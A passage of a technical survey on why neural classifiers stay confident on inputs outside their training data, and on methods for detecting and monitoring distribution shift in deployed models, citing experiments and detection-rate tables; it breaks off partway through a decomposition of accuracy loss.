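Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that the confidence of a network of ReLU units almost always approaches 1 far from the data. A ReLU unit passes on a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with 0. A network of such units is piecewise affine, meaning that the input space splits into finitely many regions with flat sides, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. Convolutional layers, skip connections and pooling preserve this property.

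Multiplying an input x by a growing number α moves αx outwards along a ray from the origin. The regions are convex, so the line segment between any two points of a region stays inside it. A ray therefore cannot leave a region and come back. Since there are finitely many regions, the ray must eventually enter one that it never leaves. In that final region the logits are f(αx) = αVx + a, where the matrix V has one row per class.

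The theorem assumes that V has no two identical rows in any region. Then for almost every x and every ε > 0, there are a scale α and a class k such that

p_k(αx) ≥ 1 − ε

and p_k(αx) tends to 1 as α grows. To see why, let v_k be the row of V with the largest product with x. The gap between class k and another class r is α(v_k − v_r)·x + a_k − a_r, which grows in proportion to α unless the two rows tie. Ties occur only for a set of directions with zero volume.

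Hein and colleagues consider the condition on V very weak and find it hard to imagine a normally trained network violating it everywhere. It can still fail in some regions. In a network without skip connections, if every unit of some layer outputs 0 throughout a region, the logits there don't depend on the input, and all the rows of V are zero. If a ray stays in such a region from some point on, the confidence is constant beyond that point.

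Suppose a two-class network has logits t and −t at distance t along some ray, so the gap between them is 2t. Its confidence is 0.88 at distance 1 and above 0.997 at distance 3. If all the training examples on this ray lie within distance 1, the network is more confident at distance 3 than on any of them.

Temperature scaling, a common correction for overconfidence, divides every logit by a constant T chosen on held-out examples from the training distribution. With T = 10, the gap in this example grows by 0.2 per unit, so the confidence reaches 0.88 at distance 10 and 0.9975 at distance 30. Confidence still approaches 1 as distance increases, so a rule that rejects inputs below some confidence threshold will accept inputs that are far enough out.

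Radial basis function networks behave differently. Their logits are weighted sums of bumps centred on the training examples, f_k(x) = Σ_l w_kl exp(−γ‖x − x_l‖²). Far from every example all the bumps vanish, the logits all approach 0, and each class has a probability near 1/K. Hein and colleagues prove that every probability is within ε of 1/K once the distance r to the nearest training example satisfies

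r² ≥ (1/γ) log(A / log(1 + Kε))

where A is the largest total difference between the weights of two classes. With ten classes, γ = 1 and A = 100, all probabilities lie between 0.09 and 0.11 beyond a distance of about 2.64. This protection relies on a useful measure of distance. Pixel distance is a poor one, so a radial basis function network on raw pixels could also be unsure about many ordinary new photographs.

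The theorem does not apply directly to images, because pixel values lie between 0 and 1 and a ray soon leaves that range. To test classifiers within the range, Hein and colleagues took random noise images, multiplied each by the smallest factor that brought the classifier's confidence to 99.9%, and then clipped the pixels back to valid values. The median factor was 1.5 for a classifier of handwritten digits (MNIST) and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. After clipping, the classifier's confidence was still above 95% on between 98.7% and 99.9% of the images, depending on the training set. At a factor of 8.1 most pixels clip to the maximum, so the CIFAR-10 classifier was confidently labelling nearly white images.

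### Training for low confidence on noise

Hein and colleagues proposed adding a second term to the training loss:

average cross-entropy + λ E[max_k log p_k(Z)]

Here Z is a noise image, and the new term is smallest when the classifier gives every class the same probability. Half of the noise images are training images with their pixels shuffled, and half are uniform noise. Both kinds are blurred, and then their contrast is restored. Training with this loss is called CEDA. A variant called ACET changes each pixel of a noise image by up to 0.3 to search for the nearby image on which the classifier is most confident, and lowers the confidence on that image instead.

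The table gives the mean confidence of three classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. With ten classes, the lowest possible value is 0.1.

| Test images | Standard training | CEDA | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.949 | 0.946 | 0.948 |
| Noise | 0.825 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.112 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.800 | 0.327 | 0.263 |
| Classrooms (LSUN) | 0.738 | 0.735 | 0.745 |
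| Other objects and animals (CIFAR-100) | 0.764 | 0.761 | 0.764 |

Neither method reduced accuracy, and both lowered confidence on house numbers as well as on noise. They made almost no difference to confidence on classrooms or on the other objects and animals. When digit classifiers were shown letters, ACET lowered their mean confidence only from 0.82 to 0.75. In effect, both methods enlarge the training support with noise images labelled "all classes equally likely", which leaves the network's output on other unseen photographs as unconstrained as before.

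ACET networks still use ReLU units, so the theorem holds for them too. The median factor needed to reach 99.9% confidence rose from 8.1 to 45.3 for CIFAR-10 but stayed at 9.9 for CIFAR-100.

Training on stand-ins for unfamiliar inputs is still a common remedy. *Optimal Transport-Induced Samples against Out-of-Distribution Overconfidence* (2026) lists noise, corrupted images, mixtures of classes and unrelated data sets as the usual choices. Someone has to choose the stand-ins in advance, which is easier if they already know which inputs the training data doesn't cover.

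### Changing the architecture

Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024) solve the far-away problem in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*. Their method, PreLoad, adds an extra class for unfamiliar inputs. An ordinary logit is a weighted sum of the features, the outputs of the last hidden layer. The extra logit is a weighted sum of the squared features, with positive weights. If an ordinary logit is t and the extra one is 0.1t², where t is the distance along a ray, the extra one is larger once t exceeds 10. Rashid and colleagues prove that, with PreLoad, no original class can have a probability approaching 1 along a ray. Under a condition like that of Hein and colleagues, the extra class eventually has the highest probability along almost every ray.

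PreLoad's extra class was trained on 300,000 miscellaneous images, and the network was then tested on noise multiplied by 10,000. With a threshold that accepts 95% of ordinary test images, standard networks accepted at least 99.4% of the noise on all five training sets, while PreLoad accepted none. A CIFAR-10 network trained to give low-confidence predictions on the same 300,000 images accepted all of the noise.

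The squared features mattered much less on realistic unfamiliar images. A CIFAR-10 classifier with PreLoad wrongly accepted 6.0% of them on average, compared with 5.7% for one whose extra class had an ordinary linear logit. The 300,000 images probably account for most of the success on realistic images. A density model fitted to a standard network's features also rejected all the far-away noise but accepted 38% of the realistic images, so solving the problem along rays does little for unfamiliar photographs.

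Many current networks use layer normalisation, which prevents their confidence from tending to 1 as an input is scaled up. It rescales the activations of each input to a standard mean and spread, so multiplying an input by 10,000 cannot make the activations in later layers grow without limit. Rashid and colleagues point out that this bounds the logits. Batch normalisation does not bound them, because it uses averages from the training data.

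Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, analyse infinitely wide networks that predict a number instead of a class. A single layer normalisation anywhere in the network keeps the expected prediction bounded however far the input is from the training data. Without layer normalisation, some training sets make the expected prediction grow without limit. They also tested small networks under a true support shift, using proteins with a larger surface area than any in training. Networks with layer normalisation explained about 50% of the variance on these proteins, compared with 31% for networks without it, although the two were nearly equal on proteins like those in training. They caution that a bounded prediction need not be correct. A classifier with bounded scores can also still be very confident, since a gap of 10 between the scores of two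 classes gives a confidence of 0.99995.

### Drift towards a constant answer

On many ordinary data sets, confidence falls as inputs become more unusual. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found that predictions drift towards the "optimal constant solution", the prediction that would give the lowest average training loss if the network had to ignore its input. Under cross-entropy, this prediction equals the class frequencies in the training data, so with ten equally common classes, each gets a probability of 0.1.

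They tested this on eight data sets with three loss functions, using convolutional networks for images and a transformer for text. The shifts included blurred or noisy images, sketches of ImageNet classes, skin lesions from patients in another country, and product reviews by new users. Two of the data sets kept the classes but replaced their subclasses, as in the CIFAR-100 task of Fang and colleagues.

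Kang and colleagues scored how unusual each test set was by training a simple domain classifier to tell it from the training data. A score of 0.5 means the domain classifier cannot distinguish the two, and 1 means it separates them perfectly. The researchers then measured the average distance between the network's predictions and the constant. This distance shrank as the score rose, fairly consistently across losses, architectures and kinds of shift.

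The product reviews are weaker evidence than the rest. To amplify the shift, Kang and colleagues kept only the reviews that the network misclassified. Networks tend to be less confident when they are wrong, so this selection alone could bring the average prediction closer to the class frequencies. Kang and colleagues also acknowledge that a high domain score does not always mean a difficult shift, since a test set drawn from one distinctive part of the training data would score high too.

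Kang and colleagues' explanation is that training leaves each layer's weights responsive mainly to a few directions, and the features of training inputs lie largely along these. The features of unfamiliar inputs line up with them less well, so the signal shrinks as it passes through the later layers. The output then comes mostly from the bias terms, the constants that each layer adds whatever the input. When Kang and colleagues set the features near the end of a network to zero, the biases alone produced an output close to the best constant answer. They measured the shrinking signal on rotated digits, noisy CIFAR-10 images and shifted ImageNet images, and found similar trends with and without normalisation layers. *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization* (2025) also reports that, in a CIFAR-10 classifier, images of house numbers have features closer to the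 origin than CIFAR-10 images do.

The features have to shrink a lot before the confidence becomes modest. Suppose a familiar input produces a logit gap of 6 between two equally common classes, and the biases contribute nothing to it. Halving the features halves the gap to 3, which still gives a confidence of 0.95. Shrinking the features to a tenth of their original size reduces the gap to 0.6 and the confidence to 0.65.

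A classifier that falls back on the class frequencies for unfamiliar inputs can still be confident. If only 0.1% of the X-rays in a training set show pneumonia, such a detector predicts "healthy" with 99.9% confidence for every unfamiliar image. Falling back on the class frequencies produces cautious predictions only when the classes are reasonably balanced.

The best constant prediction depends on the loss, so the designer can choose it by choosing the loss. In one experiment, Kang and colleagues trained a network to predict the reward for choosing each of ten labels (+1 if right, −4 if wrong) and for abstaining (always 0). The best constant prediction is then −3.5 for each label and 0 for abstaining. As they added noise to the images, this network abstained more often, whereas a standard classifier never abstained.

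The training data can also set the constant prediction that a model drifts towards on unfamiliar inputs. *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024) fine-tuned the language model Llama 2 7B on question sets that differed only in the labels on unfamiliar questions. On new unfamiliar questions, one version of the model drifted towards equal probabilities for all answers and another towards an even split between answers B and C, in each case matching the labels on the unfamiliar questions in its training set.

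Kang and colleagues report two exceptions. When they altered digits to fool a classifier, the features grew and the predictions moved away from the constant. In a network that estimates age from photographs of faces, blur pushed predictions towards the constant, but speckled noise pushed them away, towards higher ages. Kang and colleagues suspect that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. Both cases fit the mechanism, since the inputs were unusual but lined up well with what the weights respond to, and they show that unusualness alone does not determine confidence.

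### Which inputs each result covers

*Exactness at Inference* (2026) holds that outputs grow along rays in some settings and drift to a constant in others. It points to softmax outputs, which cannot exceed 1, to normalisation layers, and to features that shrink in high dimensions. The limit on softmax outputs does not stop a classifier from being confident where it has no data, because its probabilities can still approach 1.

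Confidence also depends on the length of the input. The theory of Kang and colleagues assumes inputs of length at most 1. It mostly concerns ReLU networks without bias terms, in which doubling the input doubles the logits. The logit gap is then the input's length times a rate set by its direction. Suppose this rate is 2 in a familiar direction and 0.02 in an unfamiliar one. In the unfamiliar direction, the confidence is 0.515 at length 3. At length 300 it is 0.9975, the same as in the familiar direction at length 3. The same network can therefore satisfy both results, with low confidence on short unfamiliar inputs and high confidence on long ones.

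The ray theorem's warning is therefore relevant to inputs with no natural upper limit, such as an amount of money entered in the wrong currency or a reading from a faulty sensor. Clipping inputs to the range of the training data removes most of this risk.

Unfamiliar photographs have the same range of pixel values as familiar ones, so they are rarely far out along a ray, and the drift to a constant prediction better describes how a classifier treats them. But the drift is often incomplete. Hein and colleagues' standard CIFAR-10 classifier had a mean confidence of 0.80 on house numbers and 0.74 on classrooms. Both are below the 0.95 on its own test images, as Kang and colleagues would predict, but far above the 0.1 of the best constant prediction. A drop like this can still help detect unfamiliar inputs, even though the probabilities are much too high.

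An input in the missing region can also share its most important features with a known class. A handwritten letter O is outside the support of a digit classifier's training data, but its strokes are those of a 0. Such inputs need not be far along any ray, and their features need not shrink, so a network can be about as confident on them as on its training data. Shared features are probably the main reason for the mean confidence of 0.82 on letters. According to *Noise reduction in BERT NER models for clinical entity extraction* (2026), Pearce and colleagues concluded in 2021 that this overlap of final-layer features matters more to failures of softmax confidence than extrapolation does. Overlap is probably also the more common danger in many applications, because people tend to use a classifier on inputs that resemble its training data.

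### Calibration outside the support

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are right. Held-out examples can establish this only on the training distribution, because there are no labels in the missing region. Suppose a two-class classifier has mean confidence c in that region. If its accuracy there is a under one labelling rule, it is 1 − a under the rule that swaps every label. Its overconfidence, which is mean confidence minus accuracy, adds up to 2c − 1 across the two rules, so it is at least c − 1/2 under one of them, or 0.45 when c = 0.95.

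Experiments on calibration typically report the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of predictions with similar confidence. Most of these experiments use corrupted images, which may or may not lie outside the training support, so they provide only indirect evidence about regions the training data doesn't cover.

Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, compared three older image networks with three newer ones, ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA. On ordinary ImageNet photographs the newer networks were underconfident, with a calibration error of 0.094 for ConvNeXt. As corruption became more severe, confidence rose relative to accuracy in every network. This increased the calibration error of the older networks but reduced that of the newer ones, because it cancelled some of their initial underconfidence.

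Correcting the underconfidence in advance removed that margin. Temperature scaling cut ConvNeXt's calibration error on ordinary photographs from 0.094 to 0.016, but it raised EVA's by 0.034 under the most severe corruption. After fine-tuning on images of skin lesions, the newer networks no longer became better calibrated as corruption worsened. Every architecture's calibration error rose along with its classification error, although BEiT's rose the least and ConvNeXt's remained the lowest. Hekler and colleagues conclude that the robustness on ImageNet came from extensive pre-training on similar data and not from the networks' design.

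Foundation models for tables can also fail without warning. Models such as TabPFN receive a labelled table and new rows, and predict the missing labels without further training. In *When to Trust a PFN*, Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) trace the weakness to pre-training, which draws the labelled and new rows from the same synthetic process. In their tests, a version pre-trained on drifting data did not eliminate the weakness, and its results were measurably worse on three data sets.

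Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, found much larger errors on satellite images. They trained a linear classifier on the features from each of 16 image encoders with fixed weights, mostly pre-trained networks, and then added simulated cloud to the test images. Mean accuracy fell from 0.84 on clear images to 0.34 under moderate cloud and 0.15 when cloud covered the whole image, and almost every model became overconfident. Under full cloud, the calibration errors ranged from 0.32 to 0.82. If the models had fallen back on the class frequencies, their errors would have been close to 0, because their confidence would have been about as low as their accuracy. The drift to a constant was therefore far from complete, even though the cloud left little to recognise.

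The usual corrections did not solve this overconfidence. For encoders pre-trained on satellite or aerial images, temperature scaling changed the calibration error under moderate cloud from 0.400 to 0.403. Averaging five classifiers reduced the error somewhat under moderate cloud, but increased it under full cloud for one encoder. Replacing the linear classifier with a Gaussian process, which represents uncertainty about the function itself, roughly halved the overconfidence under heavy cloud but tripled the calibration error on clear images, from about 0.036 to 0.108.

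Lehmann and colleagues suggest that a classifier can also stay confident because its features barely change, rather than because they grow or shrink. When images deteriorated, the features from encoders pre-trained on satellite or aerial images changed little, so the linear classifier stayed confident. For these encoders, about 14% of test images both had features that moved more than the median amount and received a wrong label with confidence above 0.9, compared with 6% for encoders pre-trained on everyday photographs. The evidence is correlational, and one encoder, Panopticon, was the least overconfident of all even though its features also changed little.

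## What held-out tests miss and what deployment data can reveal

Developers usually estimate a classifier's accuracy by setting aside a random part of the labelled data before training and counting the classifier's mistakes on it afterwards. These held-out examples come from the training distribution, so the average error on them estimates the risk under that distribution. If the training distribution doesn't cover a region of inputs, the held-out set contains no examples from that region, however common those inputs are in deployment.

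Suppose a classifier is right on 97% of held-out examples and on 55% of inputs in a missing region that makes up a fifth of deployment. If it stays 97% accurate on the other four fifths, its accuracy in deployment is

0.8 × 97% + 0.2 × 55% = 88.6%

The true error rate is nearly four times the measured one. Enlarging the held-out set does not close this gap. With 10,000 examples, the 95% confidence interval for accuracy runs from about 96.7% to 97.3%, and more examples only narrow it around 97%.

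Cross-validation divides the labelled data into several parts and tests on each in turn, after training on the others. The result no longer depends on a single split, but every part still comes from the training distribution. Calibration checks on held-out data have the same limitation. If the classifier's mean confidence is 97% on held-out data and 90% in the missing region, its mean confidence in deployment is 95.6%, seven points above its accuracy, even though the held-out check finds no discrepancy. Held-out data can also mislead a developer choosing between models. A second classifier with 97% accuracy on held-out data and 85% in the missing region would reach 94.6% in deployment, but its held-out accuracy would be the same as the first classifier's.

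Holding out a whole group shows how a classifier handles inputs missing from its training data better than holding out random examples does. A company with data from five hospitals can train on four and test on the fifth. This measures the error in one kind of missing region. However, the method requires labels from that region, and a sixth hospital may differ in some other way.

### Groups that were absent and groups that were only rare

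In *BREEDS*, Santurkar, Tsipras and Mądry (2020) built benchmarks in which whole kinds of object are absent from training. They grouped ImageNet's classes into superclasses and randomly assigned half the classes in each superclass to training and half to testing. In one task, the training dogs are bloodhounds and Pekinese and the test dogs are Great Pyrenees and papillons, and the correct label for all of them is "dog". The table gives the accuracy of ResNet-50, a standard image network.

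| Task | Training classes per superclass | Held-out accuracy | Accuracy on absent classes | After retraining the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity-13 | 10 | 91.5% | 62.5% | 79.3% |
| Entity-30 | 4 | 89.3% | 51.2% | 77.6% |
| Living-17 | 2 | 92.4% | 58.2% | 86.0% |
| Non-living-26 | 2 | 88.1% | 41.8% | 76.6% |

For the last column, Santurkar and colleagues retrained the final layer on labelled examples of the absent classes. They chose the learning rate that gave the best test accuracy, so these figures are slightly inflated. Even so, they show that the network's features separated the absent classes much better than its original final layer did.

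To check that the tasks were fair, the researchers showed people 20 images from each of two unnamed superclasses and asked them to sort 12 new images. People did only slightly worse on absent classes than on familiar ones. On the same two-way task, the best network was more accurate than people on familiar classes but less accurate on absent ones. The comparison somewhat favors people because they had seen things like dogs long before the study, and hiding the group names doesn't remove that experience.

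Santurkar and colleagues also varied how closely the absent classes resembled the training classes. Accuracy on the absent classes changed considerably, while held-out accuracy stayed about the same. The inputs missing from training can therefore be much harder for one classifier than for another with the same held-out score.

Held-out accuracy can still help somewhat in ranking models. In the BREEDS tasks, networks with higher held-out accuracy also kept a larger fraction of that accuracy on classes absent from training. Liu, Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* for a group that was rare but present in training. They trained income classifiers on Californians, 80% of them aged up to about 25, and tested the classifiers with the age proportions reversed. Across 22 algorithms with 200 settings each, a linear fit on held-out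 accuracy explained 84% of the variance in accuracy on the shifted data. It explained 4% for traffic-accident classifiers trained in California and tested in Oregon, where most of the accuracy drop came from a change in the relation between inputs and labels.

*Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) directly compares the effects of leaving a group out of the training data and of including only a few of its members. The classifiers predicted from US census records whether a person has a job. When all the training records came from people aged 25 or younger, accuracy fell from about 83% on held-out records to 66% in the general population. When older people were scarce but present, it fell from about 76% to 69%. Judged on held-out data alone, the classifier trained without older people looks better. Its held-out accuracy is probably higher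 because most people up to 25 are still in school, which makes their employment easier to predict.

In the second case, Cai and colleagues raised accuracy to 80% by reweighting the records they already had. The first case required new records from older people, which raised accuracy to 73%. The reweighted biased sample surprisingly did better than the sample of all ages, so the two figures may not be comparable.

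In medical examples, it is often harder to tell whether the inputs fall outside the training data's support. Camelyon17 is a collection of microscope images of lymph nodes from several hospitals, used to train classifiers to detect signs that cancer has spread. The hospitals stain and photograph their slides differently. *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan, 2022) reports a significant drop in performance on slides from a hospital absent from training, although some of that hospital's images may still resemble the training images. Cai and colleagues also cite a sepsis model from the company Epic, which hundreds of US hospitals use and which performed much worse than the vendor had claimed. A drop like that could come from kinds of patients who were missing from the training data, from kinds who were rare in it, or from a different relation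 between symptoms and sepsis.

A group missing from the training data does not always cause errors. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, trained a classifier on photographs of 100 objects taken from angles between 0° and 175°, and tested it on angles between 180° and 355°. Its accuracy did not drop, presumably because many of the objects look similar from both sides.

### Shrinking the overlap in steps

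Real data sets offer only a few sizes of missing region. *Control+Shift* varies the size continuously by using an image generator that turns a list of random numbers into a picture. Restricting the numbers to one region produces a training set, and moving the region produces test sets that overlap with it less and less. The shift intensity is the fraction of the test support that lies outside the training support:

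I = 1 − |training support ∩ test support| / |test support|

In one series, the random numbers are points on a high-dimensional sphere, the training region is a hemisphere, and the test region is the same hemisphere rotated by some angle. If the angle is 90°, the two hemispheres share half their area, so the value of I would be 0.5.

The real overlap is probably much smaller, because the sampling procedure puts each point halfway between a random direction and the centre of the hemisphere. In the 3,072 dimensions used for the smaller images, a random direction is almost exactly 90° from the centre, so nearly all the points fall in a thin band about 45° from it. Rotating the hemisphere by 30° produces a new band that barely overlaps the old one. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence that accuracy falls as overlap shrinks than of how fast it falls.

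Every standard classifier in the comparison lost accuracy as the test region moved away from the training region, even though the pictures looked nearly the same to a person. Doubling the number of training pictures from the same hemisphere made almost no difference, but training on pictures from the whole sphere removed the decline. Randomly altering the training pictures, such as by changing their colour or position, reduced the drop to around ten points. Convolutional networks, whose design suits images, lost accuracy more slowly than the others. For most classifiers, the drop in accuracy was roughly proportional to the average distance from a test picture to its nearest training picture.

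### Testing a batch of unlabelled inputs

Once a classifier is in use, its operators can collect deployment inputs, usually without labels. They can compare a batch of these with held-out training inputs to test whether both could have come from the same distribution. This comparison can reveal a shift even when no single input looks unusual when scored separately.

Statistical tests for a difference between two batches of images lose power when each image has thousands of pixel values, so Rabanser and colleagues first reduced each image to a few numbers. The best reduction overall was the classifier's class probabilities. For each class, a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the probabilities from the two batches by finding the largest gap between their cumulative distributions. With ten classes there are ten tests, so they report a shift only if at least one test is significant at the 0.5%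 level. This keeps the overall false-alarm rate at 5% or less.

The operators can also use a domain classifier. They split both batches in half, train the classifier on the first halves to tell the batches apart, and count how often it correctly identifies which batch each input in the second halves came from. If the distributions are equal, it does no better than chance. With 100 of these second-half inputs, 50 from each batch, 61 correct answers are enough to reject equality at the 5% level.

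The table shows how often each method detected a shift, averaged over ten kinds of simulated change to handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 photographs. The columns give the number of deployment images.

| Method | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests on class probabilities | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Tests on raw pixels | 3% | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| Domain classifier | 1% | 21% | 51% | 67% |

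These averages combine very different detection rates. With 100 images, tests on class probabilities detected 82% of large changes, such as heavy noise, and 14% of small ones. When a change affected only a tenth of the images, the same tests detected it 25% of the time with 100 images and 54% with 1,000. Small regions missing from the training data are even harder to detect, since a batch may contain no inputs from them. If 1% of deployment inputs fall in such a region, about 61% of batches of 50 will contain none of them.

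Reducing the inputs can also hide a shift. If a classifier of cats and dogs assigns night photographs the same mix of probabilities as day photographs, no test on those probabilities will detect the change. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that such cases are easy to construct but expect them to be very rare in practice. That expectation seems less safe for support shift, because a digit classifier shown a handwritten letter O, for example, can produce outputs like those it produces for digits.

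### Testing whether the training data settle the answers

Ginsberg and colleagues designed the Detectron, a test for shifts that are likely to cause errors. Much as in the two-worlds argument, it takes a deployed classifier f and tries to train another classifier g that is just as good on the training distribution but labels the deployment inputs differently. If such a g is easy to train, the training data did not determine what those labels should be.

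The procedure has four steps:

1. Train g on the original labelled data, with a small reward for each deployment input on which it disagrees with f. With m deployment inputs, each disagreement counts 1/(m + 1) as much as a training example, so all m together count for less than one training example.
2. Remove the inputs on which g disagreed with f, and train another classifier to disagree on the rest. Repeat up to five times, and record the share of inputs on which any of these classifiers disagreed.
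3. Carry out the same steps 100 times on fresh batches of m inputs from the training distribution. Some disagreement will occur here too, and these runs show how much is normal.
4. Raise an alarm if the disagreement on deployment inputs exceeds the 95th percentile of the normal runs.

A variant averages the probabilities from f and the new classifiers, measures how evenly the average is spread over the classes (the entropy), and compares this between the two batches. Ginsberg and colleagues tested both versions on three data sets and compared them with seven existing methods. The table gives detection rates with 10, 20 and 50 deployment inputs, at a false-alarm rate of 5%. The last column gives the highest rate among the existing methods for each number of inputs.

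| Data | Disagreement | Entropy | Best existing method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 slides | 97%, 100%, 96% | 97%, 100%, 100% | 42%, 62%, 89% |
| Heart disease records | 24%, 57%, 82% | 45%, 88%, 100% | 15%, 51%, 98% |
| CIFAR-10.1 photographs | 37%, 54%, 83% | 35%, 56%, 92% | 33%, 52%, 74% |

The heart disease records come from several countries' health systems, and CIFAR-10.1 is a later attempt to collect photographs like those in CIFAR-10. The test's advantage is largest when the shift is large and the batch is small. With 50 heart records, an ordinary domain classifier was nearly as good. Ginsberg and colleagues also report, without giving a rate, that the test quickly detected the shift when a classifier trained only on light-skinned celebrities was given photographs of people with darker skin.

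An alarm does not prove that f is wrong, since f may be right where g differs. There is some evidence, though, that disagreement and error tend to occur together. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.1, f had misclassified most of the inputs on which the new classifiers disagreed first, and accuracy on the remaining inputs rose.

The test can fail in both directions when the model is badly matched to the problem. If g is very flexible and trained for too long, it learns to disagree with f on nearly everything, including inputs from the training distribution, so the contrast between those inputs and the deployment data disappears. Ginsberg and colleagues also warn that the test may miss harmful shifts if the training data do not sufficiently narrow the choice of model within the class. The loss used to train g to disagree is another weakness. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates*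 (2025) argues that minimising the usual losses need not maximise disagreement, and proposes a replacement that differs from the loss of Ginsberg and colleagues when there are more than two classes.

### Monitoring a classifier over time

Training new classifiers for every batch takes a lot of computation and requires the original data, which privacy rules may bar a hospital from keeping. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels*, avoid both problems with D3M. They train the network's last layer to produce a distribution over logits instead of a single set. For each batch, they draw many sets of logits, convert each to probabilities, sample labels from them, and record the highest rate of disagreement with the network's average prediction. They compare this rate with the rates on batches from the training distribution. They prove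 that, under certain assumptions about the shift, D3M flags harmful changes and ignores harmless ones.

D3M picks labels at random from the predicted probabilities, so its disagreement rate depends heavily on how unsure the network is. If the network gives a class 99% probability in the missing region, a label picked this way will rarely differ from that class, so D3M is most likely to miss the confident errors of support shift. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues raise the temperature of the probabilities, but this also increases disagreement on familiar inputs.

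How well disagreement tests work also depends on the kind of model. *Pitfalls of Unlabeled Disagreement-Based Drift Detection in Streaming Tree Ensembles* (2026) adapts the idea to decision trees that learn continuously from a stream of data. It finds that disagreement is an unreliable signal of drift in these trees, and suggests this is because they cannot change quickly enough to give a different answer.

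*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) monitors classifiers that decide whether a request to a language model is harmful. The monitor compares the latest 100 or 200 scores with a fixed set of earlier scores using a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. In 86.8% of 800 simulated streams, covering four classifiers and five kinds of shift, it raised an alarm after the shift and raised none on a matching unshifted stream. With a window of 100 scores, the average delay was about 40 inputs.

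This result is limited because the streams changed from mostly harmless requests to mostly harmful ones, so the monitor could have succeeded by detecting only the new class mix. Leong also states that the experiment does not measure loss of accuracy. When ordinary traffic was more varied than the reference traffic, false alarms rose 5.4-fold until Leong recalibrated the threshold.

A few labels make it possible to monitor accuracy itself. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, point out that monitors without any labels need assumptions about the classifier's calibration, which are hard to check. Their own monitor uses a second model to guess the missing labels and a small labelled sample to correct its guesses. In its simplest form, the estimate is

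error = guessed error on unlabelled inputs + (true error − guessed error) on labelled inputs

where the guessed error is the share of inputs on which the deployed classifier differs from the second model. Suppose the guessed error is 5% on 10,000 unlabelled inputs, and 200 labelled inputs give a true error of 11% and a guessed error of 4%. The estimate is then 5% + 11% − 4% = 12%. It is correct on average however poor the second model is, provided that the labelled inputs are a random sample of deployment. If labels arrive only for routine cases, the correction will leave out the missing region as well.

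The monitor of Zhang and colleagues raises an alarm when a lower confidence bound on the average error since deployment began exceeds an upper bound on the original error by more than a chosen tolerance. The chance that it ever raises a false alarm stays below a fixed level, however long it runs. But it responds slowly to late changes. If the error is 3% for 100 days and then rises to 11.4%, as in the example of 88.6% accuracy, and the tolerance is two points, the running average does not exceed 5% until the 32nd day after the change, even with unlimited labels.

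Operators may also want to know which repair would help. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) estimates a deployed model's current performance and the gain from fixing each suspected problem when labels arrive late or are incomplete. According to the paper, a faulty data pipeline and a changed population can occur together, and simulating only one of them gives inaccurate estimates.

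### What an alarm does and does not establish

Fang and colleagues observed that a positive two-sample test does not establish that a region is missing from the training data. In the cat and dog example, suppose half the deployment photographs are taken at night. If 90% of the training photographs are from daytime, the best domain classifier assigns day photographs to training and night photographs to deployment, and is right 70% of the time. If all the training photographs are from daytime, it is right 75% of the time. With a few hundred photographs, the test will be positive in both cases, but only in the second are night photographs missing from the training data.

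The domain classifier's individual probabilities are more informative than its accuracy. For a night photograph, the ideal probability of "deployment" is 0.5/(0.1 + 0.5), or about 0.83, in the first case and exactly 1 in the second. Inputs with a probability close to 1 may therefore come from the region missing from the training data, although a finite sample cannot distinguish 0.998 from 1.

With enough data, shift tests also flag harmless differences. A domain classifier with 51% accuracy is not significantly better than chance on 100 inputs, but it is on 10,000. Rabanser and colleagues found a significant difference between the official training and test sets of MNIST, which most researchers treat as samples from one distribution. Many of the test images that stood out were sixes, and the training sixes leaned slightly further to the right. They also detected a shift in object photographs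 taken from angles that the training data really did lack, but the classifier handled those photographs well.

They suggest next labelling the deployment inputs that the domain classifier most confidently identifies as deployment data, and checking the original classifier's accuracy on them. In their experiments, this separated harmful from harmless shifts with labels for 0.1% to 1% of the deployment images. Low accuracy on these inputs is a warning sign, but it is not an estimate of overall accuracy, because the selection favours the most unusual inputs.

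### Dividing a drop in accuracy into its causes

With a labelled sample from deployment, it is possible to ask how much of a drop in accuracy comes from unfamiliar inputs. Cai and colleagues do this by introducing a third distribution of inputs, s, which is concentrated where both the training density p and the deployment density q are high:

s(x) ∝ p(x) q(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

Wherever p or q is zero, s is zero too. Let r_p(x) be the classifier's error rate at input x under the training labels and r_q(x) its error rate there under the deployment labels. The increase in error from training to deployment is the sum of three parts:

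- E_s[r_p] − E_p[r_p], the increase because deployment has more of the inputs that were already hard in training.
- E_s[r_q] − E_s[r_p], the increase because the labels changed on shared inputs.
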